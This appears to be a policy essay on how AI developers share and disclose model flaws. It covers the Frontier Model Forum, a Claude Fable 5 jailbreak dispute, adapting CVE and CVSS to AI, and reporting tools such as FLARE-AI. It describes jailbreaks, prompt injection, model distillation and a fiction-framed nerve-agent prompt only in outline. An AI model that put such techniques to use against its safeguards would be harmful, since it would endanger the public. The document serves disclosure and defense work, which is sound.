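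Some of this information has to stay secret. A public list of working jailbreaks would help attackers, and a company that expected to be named in a report might share less. But the Forum could publish the number of warnings and their average delay without naming a company or describing an attack, much as the software industry publishes the number of CVE records every year. Outsiders could then at least see whether members use the channel regularly and whether warnings arrive in time to be useful.

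### Cooperation against model copying

The best-documented use of the channel is to detect unauthorized distillation, which threatens the members' businesses as well as safety. In April 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, a Bloomberg story in the Hindustan Times, reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum for this purpose. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher" model. Companies often do this with their own models to make cheaper versions, but the three companies objected to outsiders, especially in China, collecting answers from their models on a large scale in breach of the terms of service.

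OpenAI confirmed that it took part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. The rest of the account came from unnamed people familiar with the matter. The companies wanted to detect copying better, identify who was responsible and stop unauthorized users from succeeding. Information about copying seems to belong in the agreement's second category, threats, because it concerns unauthorized users. A notice might describe a pattern of requests that one company had traced to copying, so that another could look for it in its own traffic.

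The companies had a strong financial reason to cooperate. US officials estimated that unauthorized distillation costs American AI developers billions of dollars in profit each year, according to one of the unnamed sources. There is also a safety argument, which Meserole put to Congress in June. A student model can acquire the teacher's capabilities without its safeguards, and if its developer releases it openly, anyone can use it for attacks. The nine permitted uses all serve safety or security, so this argument also helps explain why the members could use the agreement for a problem that costs them money. Because the same notice can protect both the public and the sender's profits, it is hard to say how much each motive contributed.

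Competitors can also discuss copying more easily than their own mistakes. They face the same opponent, and a copier that one company blocks may turn to another, so each gains when the others improve their defences. A notice about suspicious accounts describes what the copier did and reveals little about how the sender trains its models. But a company that reports a faulty grader admits an error, may expose a training method, and helps a rival that might otherwise have released a worse model.

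This single reported case suggests that sharing is easier when companies have a common opponent and a common loss. A training mistake usually involves neither. The case doesn't show that members share only when they have money at stake. Anthropic had published jailbreaks that worked on its own models, and the members were exchanging collections of jailbreaks before the report on copying appeared.

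The Hindustan Times reported that sharing about distillation remained limited because the companies were unsure what antitrust guidance allowed. Meserole asked Congress for clear guidance on antitrust and export control law, and said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable. If six large companies with many lawyers hesitate to share information about a common opponent, they will probably be even more careful with information about their own unreleased models.

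### A jailbreak that reached the government

Two months later, a finding by one member about another member's model led to a public dispute. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Amazon's researchers found a series of prompts that got the model to produce information useful for cyberattacks, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with the US Treasury Secretary and other senior officials, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*. On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check every user's citizenship, so it switched both models off for everyone.

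The agreement covers findings like this one, a jailbreak with consequences for cybersecurity that one member discovered in another's product. Neither IBTimes UK nor the Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* mentioned the Forum, and Amazon may also have warned Anthropic privately. The government may have asked Amazon to assess the model, in which case Amazon would naturally have replied to the government. Amazon is also Anthropic's largest investor and main cloud provider, so it had other ways to reach the company. Still, the episode shows that membership does not guarantee a developer time to fix a flaw privately. A source familiar with Anthropic's position said the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had heard nothing beforehand about a threat to national security.

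The two sides also disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Amazon had found a narrow bypass. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or remove the model, and that he had refused. When Anthropic later restored access to Fable 5, it noted that there was no agreed way to describe a jailbreak's severity, and proposed a draft scale from 0 to 4 for jailbreaks related to cybersecurity.

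The scale combines scores for how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily an attacker can discover it. If the jailbreak gives an attacker nothing new, the overall level is 0, whatever the other scores would have been. Anthropic illustrated this with Log4Shell, a software vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that could find Log4Shell before anyone else would have been dangerous, but one that finds it today gives an attacker nothing new, because every scanner already detects it.

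In November 2026 the Forum released the first version of its own framework for rating jailbreaks. The framework grades jailbreaks by the capability an attacker gains, their scope and how easy they are to deploy (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). Ferreira compared it to CVSS, the standard severity scale for software vulnerabilities. The framework is meant to provide a common method and help developers see which weaknesses need attention (Kumari, *Explained*).

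A common scale could help members decide which of one another's notices to open first. Each recipient would still need to work out its own score, because the same prompt may unlock expert help from A's model and only textbook material from B's. On Anthropic's draft scale, the score also depends on secrecy. A technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can score 0 for discoverability, and the full score once it becomes public, so a recipient that sets aside a low-rated notice would have to look at it again after a leak. Anthropic's scale does not fit a training mistake such as A's deceptive model, because it measures what an attacker gains.

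### Companies outside the Forum

The agreement covers only some of the developers that may share a flaw. If Microsoft had sent its Skeleton Key notice only through the Forum, the notice would not have reached two of the six affected companies, Mistral and Cohere, which are not members. xAI, which makes the Grok models, is not a member either.

In February 2026 the Forum said it intended to pilot voluntary sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies. In May it was still working on the expansion, and in June Meserole told Congress that all the Forum's members were party to the agreement but mentioned no one else. As of December 2026, no outside participant was publicly known. The Forum has not published the conditions for joining the pilot, so a company that wants to take part does not know what it would have to offer or promise.

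The Forum has reasons to expand slowly. It regards trust as essential to sharing, and each new participant increases the risk that a working jailbreak will leak. Some developers will also be hard to include for political and commercial reasons. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of illicitly distilling its Claude models. If the accusation is correct, their models may have picked up some of Claude's weaknesses along with its abilities. A warning from Anthropic could then be especially relevant to them, but they are among the companies that the Forum's members are trying to keep out.

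## What happens when an AI flaw is treated like a software vulnerability

Developers outside the Frontier Model Forum depend mainly on what others publish. Many proposals for AI start from the software industry's CVE list because it helps a warning reach companies that the finder of a flaw has never heard of. The list works well for ordinary bugs, but A's faulty grader would be much harder to record.

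### How the system handles an ordinary bug

Suppose a researcher finds a bug in an open-source library that reads image files. When a program uses the library to open a specially made image, the program sends back part of its memory, which may contain passwords. The researcher tells the library's maintainers privately and asks for a CVE identifier.

Numbering authorities, which include software makers, open-source projects and government security teams, assign the identifiers. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which took effect on 25 August, the first opportunity goes to the authority whose scope fits best, often the product's maker. If the flaw is already public and that authority refuses or doesn't respond for 72 hours, a supervising body must decide whether a vulnerability exists. If one does, the supervising body has another 72 hours to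 get a different authority to assign the identifier, so a maker can't keep a public flaw off the list by ignoring it.

The authority then writes the record, which must include at least one product that has or may have the flaw, and the type or cause of the vulnerability. The type normally comes from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard catalogue of the mistakes that lead to vulnerabilities. The record should also list the fixed versions. In this case, it might list versions 2.0 to 2.6 as affected and 2.7 as fixed. The maintainers release version 2.7 and tell users in an advisory to install it. After making the identifier public, the authority should publish the record within 24 hours and must do so within 72.

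Users also want to know how urgent the update is. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which FIRST maintains, rates severity from 0 to 10. Version 3.1 has simpler arithmetic than the newer version 4.0. For a flaw whose effects stay within the vulnerable program, its basic score is:

6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)] + 8.22 × V × X × P × U

C, I and A stand for the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0 for no damage, 0.22 for low and 0.56 for high. The other four factors reflect how the attacker reaches the program, how complex the attack is, what access it requires and whether a user has to cooperate. The result is rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10, and is 0 if C, I and A are all 0.

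The image bug exposes secrets but doesn't let an attacker alter data or disrupt service, so C is 0.56 and the values for integrity and availability are 0. An attacker can exploit it over the internet (0.85) with a simple attack (0.77), without an account (0.85) or help from a user (0.85). The two parts of the formula come to about 3.6 and 3.9, which add up to a score of 7.5.

### How other makers respond

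Many companies will have built the library into their own products. Because these products share the vulnerable code, the authority must use one identifier for all of them, which lets everyone see that the products have the same problem.

Each maker still has to find out whether its own product is at risk. It can announce the answer in a standard format called Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX). A VEX statement lists a product as affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation for a particular vulnerability. A maker that lists its product as not affected has to explain why, for example, that the product never calls the faulty part of the library. This is the closest thing in software to the reassessment that A would want from B, since the maker publicly commits to an answer and a reason.

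Customers may have to search many websites for these statements. The CVE Program's *CVE Announce* (2026) describes a pilot, run in a test environment, in which makers add their products' status directly to the record of a flaw in someone else's component. At a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July, Aubrey Olandt of the software company Red Hat explained that inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers still make it hard to match vulnerabilities with affected products. Customers then get false alarms that someone has to check by hand.

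Before the flaw becomes public, a coordinator needs to know how far each maker has got. *Designing Vultron* (Householder, 2022) proposed a protocol for cases that involve several parties. CERT/CC's embargo rules, described earlier, are part of the same model. Vultron records some facts once for the whole case, such as whether an embargo is in force, whether the public knows about the flaw and whether anyone is using it in attacks. It tracks other facts separately for each maker, since one may have a fix ready while another has not yet decided whether the report it received is valid. The coordinator can then see which makers would be exposed if the embargo ended that day.

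This part of the system could work for AI with little change. A coordinator could record that A had diagnosed the problem in its grader and that B was still testing its model. It would be harder to say when a developer had a fix ready, because training often makes an unwanted behaviour less common without removing it.

### The same record for a shared model failure

Suppose A tries to write a CVE record for its nerve agent flaw and the grader that caused it. B's grader has a similar design, but B wrote its own code.

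| Field | Image library | A's chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | One for every product that contains the library | One for A's model, and a separate one for B's if B has the flaw |
| Affected versions | 2.0 to 2.6 | The hosted model between two dates, if A knows and discloses them |
| Type or cause | Reading past the end of a block of memory | A grader that ignored the content of fiction |
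| How to reproduce it | Open the image | Send the prompt, perhaps many times |
| Severity | 7.5 | 0, 5.3 or 7.5, depending on how the scorer interprets the harm |
| Fix | Install version 2.7 | Filter the output now and retrain later, though neither may fully work |
| How another maker checks | Look for the library in its product | Test its model or examine its grader |

Under the CVE Program's rules, products that don't share vulnerable code, or may not, should get separate identifiers. The flaws in A's and B's models would therefore appear as two unrelated problems, although B most needs to know that their causes are similar. A grader that both companies had licensed should not get an identifier either. They would have used it internally and never sold it, and authorities should not assign identifiers to products that were never publicly available.

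Another rule comes closer to covering a shared training method. If products are vulnerable because they follow a specification that nobody can use securely, a single identifier must cover the problem. A published training recipe might count as a specification, but this method could be used securely, because A's grader could have checked the content of stories. Each faulty implementation would therefore again need its own identifier.

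The version field is a problem because A can change the model, its instructions or its filters without changing the product's name. Cattell and colleagues note that users of hosted models often cannot see which version they are using, and that outsiders can no longer reproduce a problem after the developer has fixed it. CVE has partly adapted to hosted products. Authorities can identify a product by date instead of version number, and the earlier edition of the rules, the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), already had a tag for flaws that exist only in hosted services. Dates would help if A published when its model changed, but it would still be unclear which users were at risk, because one model may be available through a website, a programming interface and other companies' products, each with different filters.

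Someone also has to establish that the flaw exists. The image either makes the program leak memory or it doesn't, but a model may comply with a prompt only twice in a hundred tries and refuse the rest. If B sends that prompt 20 times, it has about a two in three chance of seeing only refusals. Cattell and colleagues use the example of a spam filter, which everyone expects to make mistakes. A report of one missed email is of little use, but a report of an easy way to get any email past the filter is valuable. A's record would need to state how often the prompt works and under what conditions, or B could see only refusals and wrongly conclude that the flaw doesn't exist.

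A could at least name the cause, since the 2026 rules call for the "type or cause" of a vulnerability. The CWE catalogue has begun to include mistakes specific to AI. One entry covers programs that build prompts in which a model cannot distinguish a user's text from the developer's instructions. No entry obviously covers a badly designed grader, so A would have to describe it in its own words. A would also have to do this publicly, because a CVE record must refer to information that anyone can read. A company may be willing to tell B about its training in confidence but unwilling to tell everyone.

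Severity is even harder to score. The CVSS formula measures damage to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of computer systems. Instructions for a nerve agent endanger people but may leave A's systems untouched, in which case the score is 0. A scorer could instead argue that the jailbreak damages the integrity of the model's output. The score would then be 5.3 for low damage or 7.5 for high damage, if everything else is scored as it was for the image bug. Version 4.0 of CVSS lets users take human safety into account, but its base score still depends on the same three properties. The danger also depends on where the model is used, since an assistant that can order chemicals is more dangerous with this flaw than one that can only write. The jailbreak scales from Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum suit this case better because they measure what an attacker gains.

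A's flaw could be listed without a patch, because authorities should assign identifiers whether or not a fix exists. But its record would be less useful than the image library's. Users of the library know to upgrade when they see "fixed in 2.7", while A's customers may have to trust that a new filter catches most versions of the prompt until A has trained another model. If a variant gets through, the authority may treat it as a new vulnerability or as part of the old one, so the number of records would be a poor measure of the number of underlying flaws.

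A software maker can often declare its product not affected because it never used the library. B could give an equally good answer if it had never used such a grader. But if B had only tested its finished model, its answer would be weaker, because "not affected" would mean only that B had tried a certain number of prompts and found nothing. A VEX-style statement for AI would need to make clear which kind of answer B was giving.

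### CERT/CC and the early cases

Coordinators were handling flaws in machine-learning systems well before chatbots became popular. Cattell and colleagues describe two from 2019. One was in a system from the security company Proofpoint. An attacker who had enough examples and the scores the system gave them could copy its model and use the copy to plan attacks. This was the first flaw caused by a machine-learning model to receive a CVE identifier, and the remedy involved limiting the information the system returned. The other was in a malware detector from Cylance. CERT/CC published a note about it, but the flaw never received a CVE identifier.

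The Software Engineering Institute, CERT/CC's parent body, considered what would happen if machine learning flaws had CVE identifiers in *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* (2021). In March 2024, Householder suggested adding AI to CERT/CC's disclosure guidance because AI introduced variations in the process. His proposal, *CVD for AI/ML* (2024), compared the addition to the guidance's existing material on internet-connected devices. He treated AI as a special case of coordinated disclosure that didn't need a new procedure. That makes sense for notifying makers and agreeing on disclosure dates, which depend little on the technology, but the identifier, version and score depend on it much more.

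### What qualifies for an identifier today

The CVE Program is open to AI flaws. Since 2024, its rules have forbidden authorities to reject a flaw solely because of the type of technology involved. Notes from the programme's 2024 workshop presented this as "Open season on cloud! And AI! Anything!" The flaw must still be a vulnerability, which the programme defines partly by damage to confidentiality, integrity or availability and partly by conditions or behaviours that let someone violate a security policy.

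Flaws in software that uses a model can easily meet this definition. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, republished a record of one such flaw in GitLab, a software development platform. An attacker could steal the contents of a private discussion through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that a model will read. The record lists the affected versions and the releases that fixed the problem, much as a record for the image library would. A model with a deliberately inserted backdoor might also qualify, because the rules let authorities count malicious changes to a product as vulnerabilities.

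It is less clear that jailbreaks count as vulnerabilities. Under the CVE Program's 2026 rules, getting past an "inherently imperfect" method of detecting or blocking attacks should not normally count as one. The rule doesn't mention AI, but a model's training to refuse dangerous requests is arguably such a method. The exceptions given are a method that is fundamentally ineffective and one with a specific vulnerability in its implementation. The 2024 edition had a similar rule, but its example of an exception was a product that explicitly claimed to detect a specific pattern but failed to. If A had promised that its model would never explain nerve agents, a researcher would have had a better argument for an identifier under the 2024 wording than under the 2026 wording.

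A developer could still settle whether a flaw in its own model counts as a vulnerability. When a maker decides that its product has a vulnerability, other authorities should generally agree. An authority that cannot reach a clear decision should assign an identifier, so that people can at least discuss the problem under one name. If a consensus develops about a "vulnerability-like" issue, the programme must consider changing its rules. AI developers could therefore do much to establish the practice of assigning identifiers to AI flaws by requesting them for their own models.

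The programme has been working on more specific advice. The CVE Board, which approves the rules, discussed a charter for an AI working group in August 2024, and by January 2025 the group was drafting a document on when AI-related flaws should receive identifiers, according to the Board's minutes. In October 2025 the group presented a draft playbook to the Board. The draft was for organizations that release products containing AI, and covered problems such as prompt injection and bugs in how programs load model files. The group emphasized that most problems arise in the applications, not in the models themselves. No final version is publicly known.

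The programme has since shifted much of its attention to AI systems that find bugs in ordinary software. Under the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, leading AI companies could assign identifiers to vulnerabilities that their models discover. They would have to provide reproducible evidence, have people check the findings and tell the software's makers before publication. The pilot would last six months before a review. It could give AI developers experience of the CVE process, but it does not create identifiers for failures in their own models.

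### Extending CVE or building something else

The best reason to extend CVE is that security teams already use it. Security professionals who advised Longpre and colleagues on AI flaw reports stressed compatibility with CVE and CWE. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* also favours building standards for AI vulnerabilities into established frameworks such as CVE. A Stanford working paper, *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, argues that applying existing disclosure policies would make organizations more aware of weaknesses that many overlook. CVE has also grown before. According to Cattell and colleagues, the weakness catalogue and the severity scores became formal parts of the system only in the mid-2000s, years after the list began. Fields for success rates and training causes could be added the same way.

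NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and software, disagrees. Its *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that the weakness usually lies in the surrounding software. For instance, if an attacker copies a model by sending it huge numbers of queries, the model is working normally and the service has failed to limit access. This argument fits the Proofpoint case, where the remedy was to return less information, but it fits A's case poorly. A filter might stop the nerve agent instructions from reaching the user, but the model would still produce them, and a record about the missing filter would give B no reason to inspect its grader.

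The list's capacity is another concern. Infosecurity Magazine reported that security researcher Jerry Gamblin calculated an average of 174 new vulnerabilities a day in 2026, up from 132 the year before, and forecast about 70,000 for the whole year. If every working jailbreak prompt had its own record, the list would grow even faster, and most of the new records would soon be out of date. Records of causes would be fewer and stay relevant longer. AI-related records are already hard to pick out. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, built a system of AI agents to sort entries from 2021 to 2025 into those unrelated to AI, those about the AI supply chain and those about attacks on models. A developer searching the list for flaws that its own model might share would have to do similar sorting.

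Cattell and colleagues propose a separate list called Common Flaws and Exposures, which would include harms such as bias that CVE was never meant to cover. Developers would document what each model is for and what it should not do, and could later have to add common uses they had not foreseen. Automated checks would help verify reports. An independent panel would settle disputes, since a developer might otherwise dismiss a valid report by claiming the errors were within the model's normal rate. CVE also has dispute procedures, but they cannot easily be used to decide how many bad answers make a flaw. The drawback is that a second list would need the trust and participation that CVE already has, and a company that watched only one list would miss warnings on the other.

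Combining the two proposals seems more practical than adopting either alone. CVE could continue to record faults in code, including the code around models, while a separate list, linked to CVE, recorded model failures with their conditions, success rates and suspected causes. Separate identifiers for A's and B's models would then do less harm, because both could link to the same entry for the faulty grader design. Each developer could add its status to that entry, as software makers do in the CVE pilot, and note whether it had inspected its training or only tested its model. A would still have to decide how much of its grader to describe in public.

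## Sending one flaw report to every developer it concerns

Anyone with an account can discover that A's model fails, though only A can describe A's grader. Suppose an outside researcher comes up with the prompt about the novel and tries it on five companies' models, and it works on A's, B's and one other. She doesn't know why these models fail, but she has at least three companies to warn, and perhaps more, since she hasn't tried every model on the market.

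According to Longpre's talk *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* (2025), people in her position usually keep quiet because they don't know where to report the flaw, email one company, or post it on social media before someone else does. If she emails only A, B's model stays exposed. If she posts the prompt, B learns of it at the same moment as everyone who might misuse it. She could file a report with each company, but *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimated that doing this for a dozen organizations could take a day or more.

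Between 2024 and 2026, overlapping groups of researchers worked on this problem. They first asked what a developer should accept as a flaw.

### A flaw measured against the developer's own statement

The separate flaw list that Cattell and colleagues proposed in 2024 would cover any unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated intent and scope, so developers would have to publish both. A program that leaks passwords is faulty whatever its purpose, but an answer that counts as a failure in one AI product may be normal in another. Meta documented Llama 2 extensively, so outsiders could compare the model's behaviour with Meta's description. Mistral released a base model for other companies to train further and build into their own systems, but documented it sparsely, so critics had little to compare its behaviour with.

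Intent is the purpose of the system, stated with measurements wherever possible. In one sample statement, the developer promises that its malware detector will miss no more than 10% of malicious files for any customer with over 100 machines. A single missed virus would not break that promise, but a company with 500 machines could report a flaw if the detector missed 30% of its malicious files. Scope sets the limits of what the system is for and lists known problems that the developer cannot or will not fix within the next year. If a developer stated that its language model has no protection against prompt injection, it could reject reports of prompt injection.

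The finder submits inputs and outputs and argues that they contradict the statement. The developer checks whether the samples support the claim, then whether the behaviour breaks the stated intent or scope. If the developer rejects the report, the finder can appeal to the independent panel, which may examine the developer's confidential data. If the developer accepts it, the system keeps the samples and repeats the test on later versions, because retraining can bring an old problem back. Cattell and colleagues planned a trial at DEF CON, a hacker conference, and Zhu and colleagues later wrote that hundreds of testers had taken part.

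This process would help the researcher with A if A had promised that its model would not explain chemical weapons, but B might not have promised anything so specific. Developers write their own statements, so a cautious company could leave out its weakest points, although the panel could still consider harm from common uses that the statement left out. The researcher would also need a separate argument for each company. Each report goes to a single developer, and the process has no step for telling the others except the eventual public record.

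A wider definition also raises the question of which flaws to keep secret at first. Transluce, an organization that tests AI systems independently, separates security vulnerabilities from behavioural flaws in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*. It handles security vulnerabilities much as software researchers do, giving developers advance notice. These include universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards on many kinds of harmful request. Most of the weaknesses it finds in models' behaviour are classed as behavioural flaws. A problem counts as a security vulnerability only if it has a specific and feasible technical fix, which many training failures would not have.

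### A centre that passes reports on

A 2025 paper by Longpre, Appel and 32 others proposed a standard flaw report and an AI Disclosure Coordination Center to distribute it. Longpre and Appel summarized the paper in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*.

Under this proposal, the researcher would fill in one report that identifies the models, gives the time of her tests, describes the behaviour and how to reproduce it, and lists the policies it violates. She would also state how often the prompt worked, for example in 30 of 200 attempts, and add tags to help recipients decide what to deal with first.

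The centre would then work out who could help to fix the flaw. If a universal jailbreak worked on Meta's Llama and on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the centre would send the report to all four developers. A report of poisoned training data might also go to the data's suppliers and to companies such as Cursor and Perplexity, which build products on other companies' models. Other recipients could include government agencies and the sites that host models. For a sensitive flaw, the centre would also manage the embargo, and the public would receive the report when the embargo ended.

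The hardest step is finding all the recipients. Longpre and Appel acknowledge that companies often build models into their products without the public knowing, so nobody can easily list everyone who needs a report. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes one solution, in which recipients subscribe to tags. Meta might subscribe to "Llama 3.3", and a government agency to reports with consequences for cybersecurity. A small company that had built its product on Llama without announcing it could also subscribe, rather than wait for the centre to discover it. But if B subscribed only to the name of its own model, it would not receive a report about A's model. B would have to subscribe to a tag for the type of flaw, and the researcher would have to give the report the same tag.

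### Legal protection for outside researchers

A researcher may have broken a company's rules before she reports a flaw. Terms of service can forbid "reverse engineering" or automatic data collection, and read broadly, these terms cover much of what a tester does. Longpre and Appel therefore ask developers for a safe harbour, a commitment not to take legal action unless there is evidence that a researcher broke the published rules for testing. A company can also stop a researcher's work by closing her account, and the proposal covers this too, according to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025).

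HackerOne, which runs flaw-reporting programmes for others, introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith research as authorized and to refrain from legal action. They also grant limited exemptions from their terms of service and support researchers if a third party makes a claim against them (Help Net Security, *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*, 2026). Each company's promise covers only the systems it owns or controls, so a researcher who tests the same prompt on five companies' models needs a promise from all five, and the model that fails may belong to a company that hasn't made one.

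The agreements researchers sign in order to report a flaw can stop them from telling anyone else about it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, examined the programmes in which OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Both companies require participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic forbids them to disclose even resolved jailbreaks outside the programme without its consent, and OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts and findings. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that it is legally unclear whether a participant may report the same jailbreak to a second developer. If the researcher accepted A's reward for the nerve agent prompt, she might lose the right to warn B.

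A developer can instead let researchers share their reports. Anthropic did this in the programme for cyberattack jailbreaks that it opened after the dispute over Claude Fable 5. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement, and the rules explicitly allow researchers to report it to other affected companies. Researchers may also publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. The programme pays nothing and doesn't cover jailbreaks on other subjects, such as nerve agents. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want all developers' non-disclosure agreements to allow reports to governments and other developers. Both have an interest in the matter, since Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, but the companies themselves wrote the terms they object to.

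### What existing reporting forms cover

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems before designing FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI). In the table, "coordinates" means the operator has some process for sharing reports with others, such as affected companies or governments.

| System | Accepts reports about | Fields | Anonymous? | Coordinates? | Route to publication? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
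| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Its own systems | 9–20 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google's AI bug programme | Its own systems | 10–12 | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's content reports | Its own systems | 12–15 | No | No | No |
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | Its own systems | 7 | No | Yes | Yes |
| CERT/CC | Any | 23–29 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | Any | 28–45 | No | Yes | No |
| MITRE ATLAS, on attacks against AI | Any | 53 | No | Yes | No |
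| AI Vulnerability Database | Any | 13–19 | No | No | Yes |
| Mozilla's 0DIN, a bounty programme | Any | 10 | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | Any | 19 | Yes | No | Yes |
| AIAAIC, an incident repository | Any | 10 | No | No | Yes |
| OECD's proposed framework | Any | 29 | No | Yes | Yes |

Three of the 12 allow anonymous reports, nine offer a route to publication and eight coordinate with other organizations. The number of fields ranges from 7 to 53, so an answer detailed enough for one recipient may be far too brief for another. Each of the four developers' forms accepts only reports about that developer's own systems. The most useful thing a researcher knows may be that developer A's and developer B's models share a flaw, but she cannot report this to both companies with one form.

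Three of those four forms have a process for coordination, but developers don't necessarily use it to warn rivals. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers pass reports to competitors, even those whose models could plausibly have the same vulnerability, and suggest competitive incentives as a reason. Their survey examined forms and policies, so it would have missed private exchanges such as those the Frontier Model Forum says its members conduct. Even so, an outsider who reports a flaw to one company has no good reason to assume that the others will hear about it.

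Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) don't accept jailbreaks through these programmes, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automatic reply.

### One report through FLARE-AI

Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations about the design. Fourteen were academics, and nine worked for companies that develop AI models or tools, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The others came mainly from incident databases, safety groups, coordination bodies and bounty platforms. Researchers wanted a short form because a long one would discourage reports, but the people who receive reports wanted more detail. The finished form requires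 six answers and allows up to 30.

The researcher with the nerve agent prompt first answers three yes-or-no questions on the form: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the third would end the submission and direct her to the proper authorities, because even sending the evidence could be a crime. She answers yes only to the second, so the form classifies her finding as a vulnerability and shows her just the questions that apply.

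She then identifies the models. Most existing forms ask only for a model's name, but developers told Longpre and colleagues that they also need the version, the location and how the user reached the model. She selects the kinds of harm, rates their severity separately for individuals and for society, and explains how to reproduce the behaviour. The form suggests company policies that the behaviour may violate. It also asks whether she has published the flaw or intends to. Recipients considered this critical for deciding what to handle first, but only two of the 12 systems in the survey, CERT/CC's and Google's, asked for it.

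The result is a file in JSON-LD, a format that labels each piece of information for software to interpret. A recipient's system can sort the report by model, severity or type of harm without anyone retyping it, and FLARE-AI can convert it to the formats that CERT/CC and other organizations use. In the published example, a tester extracted part of OpenAI's models by combining two features of the programming interface. The file lists the flaw's severity as high, gives steps to reproduce the attack, includes a plan to disclose it within 30 days, and names OpenAI and a general flaw database as the channels for disclosure. It names no other developer, although any whose interface offered the same two features would have had reason to check it.

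In the last step, FLARE-AI preselects recipients that match the report, and the researcher decides which ones to send it to. She can add others from a list of developers, security agencies and databases, or download the file and send it herself. The preselection is based on the models she tagged, so it works best for reaching developers she already knew were affected. If she tagged only A's model, B would learn of the flaw only if she thought to add B or a coordinator realized that B was affected too.

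### Who has agreed to receive reports

Longpre and colleagues worked with CERT/CC, MITRE, the AI Incident Database, Hugging Face, the OECD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, among others. Several of them committed to connecting with the routing system. But when Zhu and colleagues announced FLARE-AI's release on 1 July 2026, it was still a demonstration that delivered reports only to "a few organizations", which they did not name. Advising on the form is also a much smaller commitment than assigning staff to read the reports it sends.

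Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* confirms that FLARE-AI connects to VINCE, the platform on which CERT/CC coordinates software vulnerabilities. CERT/CC specialists review each report and, if it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the affected developers and with companies that have built the model into other products. They can also issue CVE identifiers and public notes. Lauren McIlvenny, who advised the project from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, said that someone who spots a problem in one model usually isn't checking whether other vendors share the weakness. CERT/CC can do that checking, which makes it the most promising way to turn a report about one developer's model into a warning for another.

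A month after the release, Barton-Cooper and Gleave said FLARE-AI was at an early stage and depended on AI companies choosing to engage. Its developers have not said publicly how many reports it has delivered, and no developer is known to have fixed a model because of one. Other systems may also compete to be the single place to file reports. The Linux Foundation presented SAFE, another platform for sharing AI incidents, in August 2026 (Antipov, 2026, *Linux Foundation представила SAFE*). A bill in the United States would have NIST write standards for flaw reports and keep a central database, according to El Destape's *La herramienta que las tecnológicas no quieren que conozcas*.

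### What the design solves and what it risks

FLARE-AI removes most of the repeated work. A researcher who would have taken a day to fill in a dozen forms can complete one, and each recipient gets the details it needs to begin testing. Nobody has yet measured whether this produces more reports or faster responses. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting actual flaws they had found. This exposed confusing terms and missing options, but tested only the form. Longpre and colleagues leave reporting rates, the efficiency of triage (sorting reports by urgency) and the quality of coordination to future research. The number of flaws that developers fix would be an even better test. The independent clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would publish each model's average time to a fix, and FLARE-AI's recipients could supply the same figure.

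Sending a working jailbreak to more organizations increases the chance of a leak. If each of 12 recipients independently had a 1% chance of leaking it before the developers were ready, the chance of at least one leak would be about 11%. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that collecting flaw reports in one place could attract attackers, but say that FLARE-AI doesn't store reports centrally and that the reporter controls who receives them. This protects FLARE-AI's own servers but not the copies that recipients hold. Another safeguard is meant to give incident databases only public information and developers the full technical details. It needs careful programming because the standard file also contains the complete original report.

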